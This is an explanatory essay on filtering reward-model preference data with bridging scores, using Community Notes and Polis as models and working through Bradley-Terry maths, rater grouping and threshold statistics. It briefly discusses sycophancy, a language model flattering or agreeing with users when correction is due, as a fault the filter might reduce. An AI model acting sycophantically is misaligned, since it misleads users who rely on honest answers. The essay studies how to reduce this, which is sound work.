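# Using bridging scores to filter preference data for reward models

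## How reward models learn from comparisons, and what a bridging filter would change

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which is higher when people would be more likely to prefer the answer. Chatbot developers use it as a stand-in for human judges. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they adjust a language model so that its answers earn higher scores. Some also use the scores to pick the best of several drafts. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes how developers usually fit the reward model to the combined pairwise preferences of many crowdworkers, then optimize the language model against it. The paper also raises a concern about whose values end up in the score when these preferences are combined.

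Bridging was developed for ranking online posts and comments. A bridging system gives more weight to approval from people who usually disagree with each other than to a large number of votes from one side. The proposal is to apply this to reward models by training them only on comparisons in which groups of raters that usually disagree favour the same answer. The hope is that the resulting model will not take one group's side on divisive matters, and perhaps that it will also flatter users less. Few experiments have tested this directly, so most of the evidence comes from related work.

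### From a choice to a score

Reward models learn from comparisons, in which one or more raters see a prompt with two candidate answers and say which answer is better. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many interfaces offer a graded scale of five or eight points, and that developers commonly reduce the rating to a binary signal before training. Raters only pick the better of the two answers, so both may be wrong.

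To turn choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. It makes the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. The training loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

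$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Lambert derives this loss from maximum likelihood, so the rewards that minimize the total loss are the ones that make the recorded choices most probable.

Suppose the model currently gives answer A a reward of 1.2 and answer B a reward of 0.4. The gap of 0.8 corresponds to a 69% chance that a rater prefers A. If the rater chooses A, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37 (using natural logarithms). If the rater chooses B, which had a predicted probability of only 31%, the loss is about 1.17. Training then shifts the rewards to lower the loss. The shift is proportional to the predicted probability of the choice the rater did not make, so it is larger after the less expected choice of B (0.69) than after a choice of A (0.31). Only the gap between the rewards matters, so rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same losses.

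### What pooled training does with a disagreement

Now let 100 raters judge the same comparison: 60 from one group, who all prefer A, and 40 from another, who all prefer B. Pooled training puts the hundred choices together with no regard for group. Write Δ for the reward of A minus the reward of B. The total loss is

$$-60 \log \sigma(\Delta) - 40 \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

and it reaches its minimum where the pull of the 60 choices balances the pull of the 40, that is, where 60(1 − σ(Δ)) = 40σ(Δ). This gives σ(Δ) = 0.6, and so Δ = log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41 in favour of A.

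That accurately describes the pool, since a rater drawn at random has a 60% chance of preferring A. But a developer who picks the higher-scoring answer gets A every time, rather than 60% of the time, and reinforcement learning also pushes a model towards A. The 40 choices of B shrink the gap between the scores but cannot reverse it. The direction of the gap also depends on which raters are recruited. If 40 raters came from the first group and 60 from the second, with everyone's opinions unchanged, B would score 0.41 higher than A.

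Taking the majority vote before training strengthens the effect. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) notes that this is standard practice when several annotators judge the same comparison. The 60–40 split then becomes a single choice of A. The loss on that choice keeps falling as the gap grows, so only the other data and the limits of training limit the gap.

The majority effect can occur even when no two people judge the same comparison. If each comparison has one rater, and 60% of the raters come from one group and 40% from another, then across many similar prompts the training data contain three choices reflecting the first group's taste for every two reflecting the second's. *PAFO* (2026), a proposal for personalized reward models, starts from this effect and treats a model trained on the full mixture as majority-oriented.

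When there are more than two answers, pooling raters' choices amounts to Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every alternative a voter ranks below it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that standard preference learning implicitly combines choices this way when the data omit something that affects them, such as differences between raters. As a result, raters can gain influence over the model by misreporting their preferences.

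Pooling the choices also hides who disagreed with whom. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that when annotators' preferences differ, pairwise choices alone do not identify the hidden types of annotator behind them. In an example reproduced in Mansoor's *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), 22 annotators split 11 to 11 between two one-line summaries of a post about a road trip across the US. That total could come from two camps with different ideas of a good summary. It could also come from annotators who mostly had little preference either way, which is more likely because the two summaries are close in content.

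### Ranking by agreement across a division

Counting votes by group can distinguish between such explanations. The table below shows how a very simple rule works with 60 raters from group 1 and 40 from group 2. The rule keeps a comparison only if a majority of each group prefers the same answer.

| Group 1 (A–B) | Group 2 (A–B) | Total (A–B) | Reward gap after pooled training | Rule of agreement between groups |
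|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–0 | 0–40 | 60–40 | 0.41 for A | discard |
| 36–24 | 24–16 | 60–40 | 0.41 for A | keep |
| 58–2 | 12–28 | 70–30 | 0.85 for A | discard |
| 33–27 | 24–16 | 57–43 | 0.28 for A | keep |

Pooled training treats the two 60–40 comparisons identically, but the rule of agreement distinguishes between them. The rule also keeps a 57–43 comparison and discards a 70–30 one, because most of those 70 votes come from one side. A *contested comparison* is one in which the majorities of different groups prefer different answers.

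The best-known system that works on this principle scores short written notes rather than AI answers. Twitter began piloting it as Birdwatch on 25 January 2021, and it now runs on X as Community Notes. Users attach explanatory notes to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. At first, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the algorithm that replaced this simple count. It infers from past ratings which raters tend to see things differently, so nobody has to declare a party, and it gives a high score only to notes that raters with diverse viewpoints find helpful. In *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with the team that built the system, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues give resistance to manipulation as one reason for not simply adding up votes, since both the data and the code were public.

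Changing the rule seems to have helped. In a survey from December 2021, people who saw notes selected by the bridging algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes that met the old supermajority rule. Readers also found the bridging notes more helpful than the baseline ones, by about three percentage points among Democrats and about ten among Republicans. But Wojcik and colleagues used the same survey to choose their algorithm, so these results probably overstate how well it works. A later survey, which included notes that scored too low for public display, found a reduction of 26%. Notes are also brief corrections, often with a source, attached to one claim, while a chatbot's answers range much more widely, so the result is encouraging for bridging as a selection rule but only weak evidence about reward models.

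Ovadya (2022) made the general case for bridging in *Bridging-Based Ranking*. He argued that platforms reward people who stir up conflict when they promote whatever draws clicks and viewing time, and he named Birdwatch as an early trial of the alternative. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) extended the idea beyond social media feeds in *Bridging Systems*. They define a system as bridging to the extent that it increases mutual understanding and trust across divides, and they call the pattern that Community Notes checks for "diverse approval". They trace this pattern to older systems, including YourView, a forum that operated in Australia before the 2013 federal election and gave commenters credit for support from people who disagreed with them. Another is Polis, a consultation tool used in Taiwan, which groups participants into clusters by their votes and highlights statements with support across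 the clusters.

Ovadya and Thorburn say the evidence for diverse approval as a signal is limited, and they warn that the signal may favour shallow content, such as cat memes. The warning also applies to AI answers, since a bland answer that offends nobody could win approval from every group.

### The proposal as a pipeline

Applied to preference data, bridging becomes a procedure of four steps.

1. **Collect overlapping judgments.** Several raters judge each comparison, because a single choice cannot show agreement between groups. The number of raters who judge the same comparison is its *overlap*.
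2. **Divide the raters.** The developer sorts them into *rater groups*, by stated identity, stated opinion or past rating behaviour.
3. **Score each comparison.** The developer computes a *bridging score*, a number that is high only when rater groups that usually disagree favour the same answer.
4. **Train on those that pass.** A *bridging filter* keeps a comparison only if its bridging score passes a threshold, and the reward model trains on what is left.

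A bridging filter would change which comparisons the reward model is trained on, but not the Bradley-Terry loss. Developers already filter comparisons on other grounds. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that Anthropic, in work from 2022, included only comparisons on which the crowdworker expressed more than the weakest available preference, then treated them all as binary and weighted them equally. A bridging filter could easily remove comparisons that this filter keeps, since a strong preference may also be strongly partisan.

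A reward model can score any answer to any prompt, so it still scores answers to the kinds of prompts the filter removed, extrapolating from the comparisons that remain. Removing a comparison therefore does not set the reward gap between its two answers to zero. If the remaining comparisons favour a tone or vocabulary that one group uses more, the scores on contested subjects can still favour that group.

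Two related methods still use the contested comparisons. A developer can model each group's approval separately, as *PAFO* does with a specialized reward model for each group, and decide later how to combine them. Or a developer can keep contested comparisons in the training set but give them less weight. This is a variant of the example weighting that *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) applies to reward models. A bridging filter allows only weights of one and zero.

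### Why one filter might reduce two faults

A *polarized reward model* is one whose scores follow one group's preferences over another's where the two disagree. The pooled model in the 60–40 example fits this definition, although nobody intended to favour the larger group. The term is narrower than "polarization" in politics, where *Bridging Systems* distinguishes differences in policy positions from emotional dislike of the other party. A reward model can follow one side's positions without that dislike.

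*Sycophancy* means agreeing with or flattering the user when the situation calls for correction or qualification. Lambert traces it to the raters, because people like to hear that they are right and labelling instructions seldom address sycophancy. He also mentions a question inspired by the researcher John Schulman about whether the person who wrote a prompt should judge the answers, since that is the person the answers can flatter.

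The filter is meant to reduce polarization by removing contested comparisons, where choosing either answer puts one group's preferences above another's. It could also reduce sycophancy, though less directly. Suppose a user writes that rent control obviously works and asks for confirmation. One answer agrees warmly, and the other describes the evidence as mixed. Raters who share the user's opinion may well prefer the warm answer, while raters who reject that opinion prefer the qualified one. The filter then discards the comparison as contested, so the reward model doesn't learn from it to favor agreement. Baxter and colleagues report that Community Notes raters who have disagreed substantially in the past tend to agree that a note is helpful only when it is also very accurate. If that held for AI answers, the surviving comparisons would teach the reward model to favor accuracy rather than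 agreeableness.

The extra step depends on flattery dividing raters along the same line that separates the groups. Agreement with a political opinion plausibly does, but praise for a mediocre poem or reassurance about a weak business plan isn't obviously partisan. Raters in both groups may prefer the kinder answer, in which case the flattering choice gets a high bridging score and enters the training data.

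## How the rater groups could be identified

Whether a flattering answer passes the filter depends on how the developer groups the raters. The developer could ask raters who they are, ask where they stand on the issue in the prompt, infer groups from their past choices, or test each comparison against many groupings at once.

### Asking raters who they are

The simplest method is to ask raters their party, country, religion or age and group them by their answers. This works from a rater's first comparison, but only if someone collected and kept the answers. *MixDPO* (2026) notes that a preference dataset released by Anthropic drew on about 115 annotators and doesn't include details about who judged what, so developers can't split it by party. Two newer datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, include these details. PRISM's sample is skewed, though, with over 40% of its raters coming from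 the US and UK, according to *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026).

Stated identity is only useful if the groups choose differently. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) looked for such differences in content moderation. They showed 1,000 crowdworkers pairs of similar, often toxic comments that mentioned different social groups, and asked whether it would be unfair to delete one and keep the other. They chose pairs that had divided earlier raters. Age, education and politics all affected the answers, while gender and race had no clear effect.

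The clearest political difference was between Democrats and independents, so a filter that compared only Democrats and Republicans would miss it. Republicans had 1.10 times the odds of Democrats of accepting unequal treatment, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.07). Independents had 0.81 times the odds of Democrats, a clear but not large difference. If 40% of Democrats accepted unequal treatment, about 35% of independents would, and most people in both groups would still give the same answer.

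Lerner and colleagues also trained separate classifiers on each group's labels. Classifiers trained on Republicans' labels predicted Democrats' labels about as well as those trained on Democrats' labels did (58.0% against 57.7%, where guessing scores 50%). Classifiers trained on labels from different genders, races and age groups did differ in accuracy on a common test set, but they didn't reliably do best on the group whose labels they were trained on. The training sets also differed in size, and the labels were raters' guesses about what the average American would say. These results are weak evidence that group identity changes a trained model, and they don't suggest that party does.

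Later work finds a clearer but still small effect. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate AI answers to gender-related prompts. Conservatives rated the answers about 27% higher for emotional awareness than liberals did. The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from each group, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's.

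Raters within each group disagreed a lot. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement on toxicity was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. With about three raters per answer, as in this dataset, the "liberal majority" on a given answer may be one person, and another liberal could easily have rated it differently.

Country may be a stronger division than party. Agarwal and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's country from their answers to an international values survey. For 500 people in five countries, it was right 89.4% of the time, against 20% by chance. They then used language models to turn survey answers into synthetic comparisons, and found that DPO on one country's comparisons brought a model's answers closer to that country's cultural profile. But these comparisons were written to bring out differences in values, which ordinary chatbot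 prompts mostly don't do. The classifier also combined answers to dozens of questions, so it could tell two countries apart even if most people in both gave the same answer to most of the questions.

Other results suggest that demographic groups don't always matter. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected ten judgments per scenario on which of two actions was better, across a large set of scenarios. Raters in all the recorded demographic groups chose actions showing a given trait at similar rates. These rates are averages over many scenarios, so they could hide disagreements between groups that run in opposite directions on different scenarios. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found that the groups that matter vary by dataset, and that in some datasets individual taste may matter more than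 any group. So a developer should check how often the majority preferences of the chosen groups differ before using those groups to filter data.

### Asking raters where they stand on the issue

Party is often a poor guide to what someone thinks about a particular question, so a more direct method is to ask raters their views on it. If a prompt is about rent control, the developer splits raters into supporters and opponents, whatever their party. PARETO, a project that sorts people into sides issue by issue, finds that many of these sides don't line up with the liberal-conservative axis.

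Grouping raters by their positions requires a label for the issue each prompt raises and every rater's position on that issue. Both are expensive to collect for a dataset that covers thousands of topics, and some prompts, such as a request to fix a spreadsheet formula, raise no issue. Raters with no opinion belong to neither side. Asking raters for their opinion just before showing them the answers might also push them to choose answers that match it, which would exaggerate the division between the groups.

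The wording of the question can also reverse the apparent difference between groups. In the study by Lerner and colleagues, raters aged 38 and over had lower odds than younger raters of accepting unequal treatment themselves (0.85 times), but higher odds of saying that the average American would accept it (1.27 times).

A developer must also decide whether to ask raters about values or facts. Agarwal and colleagues kept 41 of 59 groups of survey questions, choosing those about what people ought to do and dropping those about personal habits or how the world is. That suited a dataset about values, but a bridging filter probably needs some of the factual questions. Two raters can both want vaccine policy to save as many lives as possible and still prefer opposite answers because only one of them thinks the vaccines are safe.

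### Inferring groups from past choices

Community Notes infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings using matrix factorization, and a version of this method could in principle work for comparisons. The developer would start by giving every rater and every comparison a small random number, positive or negative. The model would predict that a rater prefers answer A if the rater's number and the comparison's number have the same sign, and answer B if the signs differ. The developer would then go through the recorded choices, adjusting both numbers to make each prediction more accurate. Raters who made the same choices on the same comparisons get the same adjustments, so their numbers move together, while the numbers of raters who made opposite choices move apart. After many passes, the numbers place raters along an axis, and the developer can treat the two ends as rater groups.

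Polis, the consultation tool, uses clustering instead. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, posted February 2026) describes the steps. Polis fills each missing vote with the average vote on that comment, compresses the table of votes so that each participant becomes a point on a plane, and groups nearby points.

Both methods need raters to judge many of the same comparisons. If every rater judged different ones, the table of choices wouldn't show who agrees with whom. Two raters who share no comparisons can still be linked through a third who shares some with each of them, but there have to be enough links.

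A few shared comparisons aren't enough to group raters, because people's choices are noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), raters judged some comparisons twice and picked the same side both times in 68% of 75 cases. The sample is small, but 68% is the rate you would expect if people went against their own settled preference one time in five (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Two raters with identical tastes would then agree on only 68% of shared comparisons, and two with opposite tastes on 32%.

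Suppose the developer puts two raters in the same group if they agree on most of the comparisons they share. Even with identical tastes, they would end up in different groups this often:

| Shared comparisons | Chance of wrongly separating two raters with identical tastes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 24% |
| 11 | 10% |
| 21 | 4% |

Real data would need more than this, because the calculation assumes that raters from different groups have opposite preferences on every comparison. In practice they would agree on many comparisons, and those don't help separate the groups.

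*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) also suggests that a few judgments reveal little about a rater. It uses a language model to predict some of a rater's judgments from the rater's past ones. With one past judgment, the score on harmlessness labels was 0.443, no better than the 0.445 of a control based on other raters. With eight, it was 0.501, against 0.460 for the control.

Community Notes has far more data. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted its basic model on 212.9 million ratings from 1.07 million raters, about 200 per rater on average. Many raters were still hard to place because the model pulls raters towards the centre by default, which leaves those with few ratings in the middle whatever their views. Two distinct political camps appeared only among raters with at least 50 ratings, whereas each person in the data that Ali and colleagues collected rated five answers.

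One way around this is to use the content of the answers. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) models each rater's preferences as a function of the prompt and the answers, so it can relate choices about different comparisons. The only extra data it needs is a rater ID for each choice, which need not identify the person. It still has to estimate each rater's tastes from noisy choices.

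### Whether one axis is enough

Community Notes places each rater on a single axis. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one axis is enough by hiding 2% of the ratings and predicting them with different numbers of axes. On a scale where "not helpful" is 0 and "helpful" is 1, the typical error was 0.377 with no axis, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. The second axis reduced the error about a quarter as much as the first, and the third barely reduced it. When they randomly shuffled the ratings, the improvement disappeared.

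They interpret the first axis as left versus right, and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. To check that the second axis doesn't just reflect which topics people rate, they estimated raters' positions without using any notes about COVID or Ukraine, then predicted ratings on those topics. The second axis reduced prediction error by 0.064 for COVID and 0.070 for Ukraine, compared with 0.049 and 0.031 for the first.

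That is good evidence for a second kind of disagreement, but it is less certain that "trust" is the right label for it. The second axis in the COVID and Ukraine test matched the "trust" axis from the main analysis only loosely. Andreou and Sirivianos had no direct measure of trust in institutions, and they say that part of the second axis may reflect region, language, or how generously people rate.

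If raters also disagree along a second axis, a bridging filter based on party can miss that disagreement. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans trust health agencies and prefer an answer that relies on them, while the other 30% of each party prefer an answer that doesn't. The filter keeps the comparison because a majority of each party agrees, even though people who trust the agencies and people who don't prefer different answers. Community Notes is less exposed to this problem. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divide raters politically, it publishes 71.5% of those nearest the middle of the second axis and 11.7% of those furthest from the middle. The notes far from the middle get lower helpfulness estimates even in a model with one axis.

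The axes for AI answers could be quite different. Agarwal and colleagues point out that PRISM and Community Alignment mainly capture preferences about generic assistant answers, rather than the values behind those preferences. The strongest division in such data might be between people who like long answers and people who like short ones. A filter built on that axis would find answers that both groups like, but it would do little to find answers that people with different politics both like.

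### Checking many divisions at once

Suppose a user asks whether to live with a partner before marriage. Answer A treats it as a practical decision, and answer B advises waiting. The table shows how 100 raters might vote, with the same raters divided into two groups in three different ways. The last two columns show the result of the majority rule from the earlier example and the lower of the two groups' support for A.

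| Division | Votes (A–B) | Votes (A–B) | Majority rule | Lower support for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Democrats 32–18 | Republicans 28–22 | keep | 56% |
| Religion | Religious 8–32 | Not religious 52–8 | discard | 20% |
| Age | 50 and over 18–32 | Under 50 42–8 | discard | 36% |

Raters agree on the comparison across party lines, but not across religious or age groups. If the developer has asked raters only about party, the comparison enters the training data as an example of agreement.

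Blair and colleagues object to Polis and a similar platform, Remesh, on these grounds. Each relies on a single partition of participants into groups, which may miss other important divisions. Their alternative is to let the comments themselves define the groups. Every comment *y* splits participants into those who approve it and those who disapprove. Another comment *x* bridges that split if both sides tend to approve *x*. The overall score of *x* is its average over the splits made by all *m* comments:

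$$B(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{y} s(a_y, d_y; w_y)$$

Here *a* is the share of *y*'s approvers who approve *x*, *d* is the share of *y*'s disapprovers who approve *x*, and *w* is the share of all participants who approve *y*. The function *s* turns these into a score for one split. The score would be the lower of *a* and *d* under Remesh's rule, and their product under Polis's rule. In an example from the paper, one of *y*'s two approvers and three of its four disapprovers approve *x*, so the score is 1/2 under Remesh's rule and 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 under Polis's rule.

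They prove in their first theorem that a bridging score must be an average of this kind if it meets three conditions. Swapping participants' identities must not change the score, nor must duplicating every participant. The score over two sets of comments combined must be the weighted average of the two sets' scores.

I would question that last condition for a filter, because averaging lets common divisions outweigh rare ones. The lower support for A averages 37% across the three divisions in the table. If eight of ten past comparisons had split the raters by party, one by religion and one by age, the average would be 50%, without anyone changing their mind about this comparison. Taking the lowest score over all splits would avoid this, but then the split from one trivial comparison could override all the others. Blair and colleagues suggest giving less weight to splits from comments that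 are platitudes or off-topic, which seems like a sensible compromise.

They also show that the rules used by Polis and Remesh reward different things. Imagine 70 people in one group and 30 in another, with 60 approvals in total. Remesh's rule gives the highest score when 60% of each group approves, which means 42 people and 18. Polis's rule prefers 30 from each group, because that creates the most pairs of approvers from opposite sides. Blair and colleagues develop this second idea into a measure called pairwise disagreement. It takes every pair of people who approve a comment and adds up how often the two disagree about other comments. They prove that this is equivalent, up to a constant, to averaging

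$$s = 4w(1-w)\,a\,d$$

over all the splits. This fits the basic idea of bridging, but it is awkward for comparisons. If 30 of 70 people in the larger group choose answer A, then 40 choose B, so the comparison is contested. Pairwise disagreement would still score A higher in that case than if 60% of each group had chosen it. Rules that reward equal support across groups, like Remesh's, suit a bridging filter better. Blair and colleagues also define a family of such rules, which range from counting total approval to counting only the less favourable group.

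Their experiments support the criticism of using a single partition. In approval votes from the 2007 French presidential election, 47% of voters approved of François Bayrou, a centrist. Both of their main measures ranked him first, while Polis's clustering method ranked him 11th out of 12. The Polis method also became unreliable when they hid more than half of the votes, while their own measures were much more reliable. Real Polis conversations typically have only about 15% of the possible votes.

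The method extends easily to comparisons, with "prefers answer A" replacing "approves". In the comparison that defines a split, either answer can be called A, because swapping them leaves every other score unchanged. The difficulty is that scoring one comparison against another requires people who judged both. Ali and colleagues had 1,095 people each rate five of 1,761 answers, so at most 10,950 of the roughly 1.55 million possible pairs of answers (0.7%) have a rater in common. A developer would have to collect data specifically for this method, with a smaller set of comparisons and many more judgments from each rater.

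### Privacy and false identities

Grouping raters by stated identity requires a developer to hold information about their politics or religion, and combining several answers can make people easy to identify. The data used by Lerner and colleagues included only five non-White Republican women aged 38 or over, which is also too few to give a reliable majority.

Inferring groups avoids asking raters questions but doesn't remove the privacy problem. Andreou and Sirivianos cite work by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti showing that the axis in Community Notes lines up with an independent left-right scale. A developer who fits the same kind of model to rater IDs may therefore end up estimating each rater's politics, even though no rater disclosed them. Deleting these estimates after scoring the comparisons would reduce the risk.

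A bridging filter also gives raters a reason to lie about who they are. Suppose all six Democrats prefer answer A and three of four Republicans prefer answer B. The comparison is contested, so the filter discards it. If three of the Democrats had registered as Republicans, the apparent Democrats would favour A by 3–0 and the apparent Republicans would favour it by 4–3, so the filter would keep the comparison and the reward model would learn to score A higher. Pooled training would use the same 7–3 vote in both cases. Raters could also block a comparison by posing as members of the other group and voting against the answer that both groups really prefer.

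Inferred groups are harder to fool, because a rater has to choose like the other side on many comparisons before being counted as one of them. Those choices also help the other side, which discourages deception. But Andreou and Sirivianos cite simulations by Truong and colleagues in which small coordinated groups manipulated which Community Notes appeared. Paid raters may have less interest in steering a model than political activists do, but they might misstate their identity to qualify for a job that needs more Republicans. Developers could make this harder by collecting identity answers before advertising a particular task, and by checking whether raters who claim to belong to a group ever choose like the rest of it. The second check needs care, since it could also exclude honest people with unusual views.

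## Scoring a comparison and deciding whether to keep it

Once the raters are in groups, the developer has to turn the votes on each comparison into one number. If the groups are known, the developer only needs to count the votes in each group. If the developer has instead placed raters along an axis based on their past choices, the model used to place them can also produce the score.

### Scores for known groups

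The *lowest-share score* of an answer is the share of raters who prefer it in whichever group likes it least. The *product score* multiplies the groups' shares together. Remesh uses the lowest-share score for comments, and Polis uses the product score. The groups could agree on either answer in a comparison, so the developer scores both and uses the higher score as the comparison's bridging score.

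Suppose 12 raters in group 1 and 8 in group 2 judge three comparisons, and the filter keeps any comparison whose lowest share is at least 0.6. Answer A has the higher score in all three.

| Comparison | Group 1 for A | Group 2 for A | All raters for A | Lowest share | Product | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 of 12 | 2 of 8 | 65% | 0.25 | 0.23 | drop |
| 2 | 9 of 12 | 6 of 8 | 75% | 0.75 | 0.56 | keep |
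| 3 | 12 of 12 | 4 of 8 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | drop |

Comparison 3 has more support overall than comparison 2, but all of the extra support comes from group 1. The filter drops comparison 3 because group 2 is evenly split on it.

Unlike the lowest share, the product score allows strong support in one group to make up for weak support in the other. A threshold of 0.36, the product of two groups at 0.6 each, would keep comparison 3. To guarantee a majority in both groups, the threshold would have to be above 0.5, which two equally favourable groups reach only at about 71% each. The threshold would also have to change with the number of groups. The lowest share is easier to interpret, but with many small groups it increasingly depends on which groups happen to contain a few unusual raters.

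### How often chance looks like agreement

Twenty raters are a small sample, so an answer can reach 0.6 by chance. Suppose the people each group represents are evenly split between the two answers. To reach 0.6, an answer needs at least 8 of the 12 votes in group 1 and 5 of the 8 in group 2. The first happens 19.4% of the time and the second 36.3%, so both happen together 7.0% of the time. Either answer could win this way, so the total probability is about 14%.

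The table below repeats the calculation for other numbers of raters and adds a case of real agreement, in which 70% of each group prefers answer A.

| Raters (group 1 + group 2) | Evenly split groups: chance of passing | 70% of each group prefers A: chance of passing for A |
|---|---|---|
| 3 + 2 | 25% | 38% |
| 12 + 8 | 14% | 58% |
| 24 + 16 | 7% | 70% |
| 48 + 32 | 2% | 82% |

If a dataset contained equal numbers of these two kinds of comparison, and each comparison had 20 raters, about a fifth of those that passed would falsely show agreement. When opinion is evenly split, chance is equally likely to favour either answer, so these errors would mostly add noise to the reward model's scores rather than bias them towards one group.

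Contested comparisons pass less often, but those that pass by mistake usually favour the larger group. If 70% of group 1 prefers A and 70% of group 2 prefers B, the comparison passes about 5% of the time. Around 85% of those passes favour the larger group's answer, because a sample of eight is more likely than a sample of twelve to have a majority that differs from its group's. Recruiting equal numbers from each group would remove this bias.

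More raters would reduce all of these errors but cost more money. A developer can also demand stronger evidence from the existing raters. The filter can calculate the probability that more than half of the whole group prefers the answer, instead of comparing the observed share with 0.6. If every true share is equally likely beforehand, 6 votes out of 8 give a probability of 91%, and 5 out of 8 give only 75%. A filter that requires 90% in each group therefore needs at least 9 votes out of 12 in one group and 6 out of 8 in the other, which comparison 2 just meets.

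This confidence bound cuts the share of evenly split comparisons that pass by mistake from 14% to 2%, about as low as quadrupling the number of raters would. But the filter also loses more real agreements, keeping only 27% of the comparisons on which 70% of each group agrees, down from 58%.

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) uses a similar rule to map who supports whom on Community Notes. It estimates the probability of a helpful rating from one contributor's ratings of another's notes, and counts the relationship as positive only if the estimate is at least 0.6 and its variance is at most 0.05. Requiring both a high estimate and low variance suits comparisons too, but a filter would need a much lower variance limit, since two helpful ratings out of two satisfy this one.

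### A threshold or a weight

In a group of eight, one vote moves the share by 12.5 percentage points, so a single rater can decide whether a comparison passes. Continuous weights make the effect of each vote more gradual. For example, the weight could be zero when the lowest share is one half or less, and rise in a straight line to one when both groups are unanimous. Comparison 2 would get a weight of 0.5. If one of its supporters in group 2 changed sides, the weight would fall to 0.25, and if two did, it would fall to zero. The 0.6 threshold would keep the comparison at full weight after the first change and drop it after the second.

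In training, the weight multiplies the comparison's loss. This changes how much the comparison influences the reward model relative to the rest of the data, but not which answer it favours. A contested comparison labelled with the majority's choice still pushes the model towards that answer, even at a weight of 0.1. If nothing else in the data bears on the matter, enough training will produce a large gap between the two answers' rewards. So the weight should reach zero where the groups split, as it does in the straight-line rule. Using the lowest share as the weight would leave comparison 1 in the training set at a quarter of full weight.

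Weights don't solve the problem of chance agreement, however. In the mixed dataset described above, with 12 and 8 raters, evenly split comparisons would receive about 21% of the total weight under the straight-line rule, and they make up 19% of the comparisons that pass the 0.6 threshold. A threshold also has the advantage that anyone can check that at least 60% of the raters in each group chose the winning answer in every comparison the model trained on. A developer could combine the two approaches by using a confidence bound to exclude comparisons with weak evidence and then weighting the rest.

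### The Community Notes score

Community Notes doesn't count votes in fixed groups. The model that Wojcik and colleagues published predicts the rating that rater *u* gives note *n* as a sum of four parts:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

A rating is 1 for "helpful" and 0 for "not helpful", and later versions add 0.5 for "somewhat helpful". The global mean μ reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and the rater intercept *i_u* is higher for lenient raters. The rater factor *f_u* and note factor *f_n* are positions on the inferred axis, and their product is positive when rater and note are on the same side. The note intercept *i_n* is how much better the note is rated than the leniency and viewpoints of its raters would predict.

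*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes fitting a note as drawing a line through its ratings, plotted against the raters' positions on the axis, with the raters' numbers held fixed. The slope of the line is the note factor. Its height at the centre of the axis, after subtracting the global mean and the raters' leniency, is the note intercept. Support from only one side produces a steep line, while support from both sides produces a flat, high one. The intercept is the bridging score because it estimates what a rater with no lean would think of the note.

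Sometimes the ratings don't determine the line. If all the raters are at the same point on the axis, a high flat line and a steep sloping one can fit equally well. Regularization then determines which line the model fits, by adding a penalty for large numbers to the squared prediction errors. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each intercept but only 0.03 times the square of each factor. Explaining the ratings by viewpoint therefore adds one-fifth as much penalty as explaining them by the note's general appeal with a number of the same size, so the model uses viewpoint first.

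The table shows the effect for a note with ten ratings, assuming that the global mean and rater intercept sum to 0.2 for every rater and that all the raters' positions are already known.

| Ratings | Note factor | Note intercept | Note intercept if both penalties were 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 raters at +0.5, all "helpful" | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| 5 at +0.5 and 5 at −0.5, all "helpful" | 0 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
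| 5 at +0.5 "helpful", 5 at −0.5 "not helpful" | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 at +0.5 "helpful"; at −0.5, 2 "helpful" and 3 "not helpful" | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

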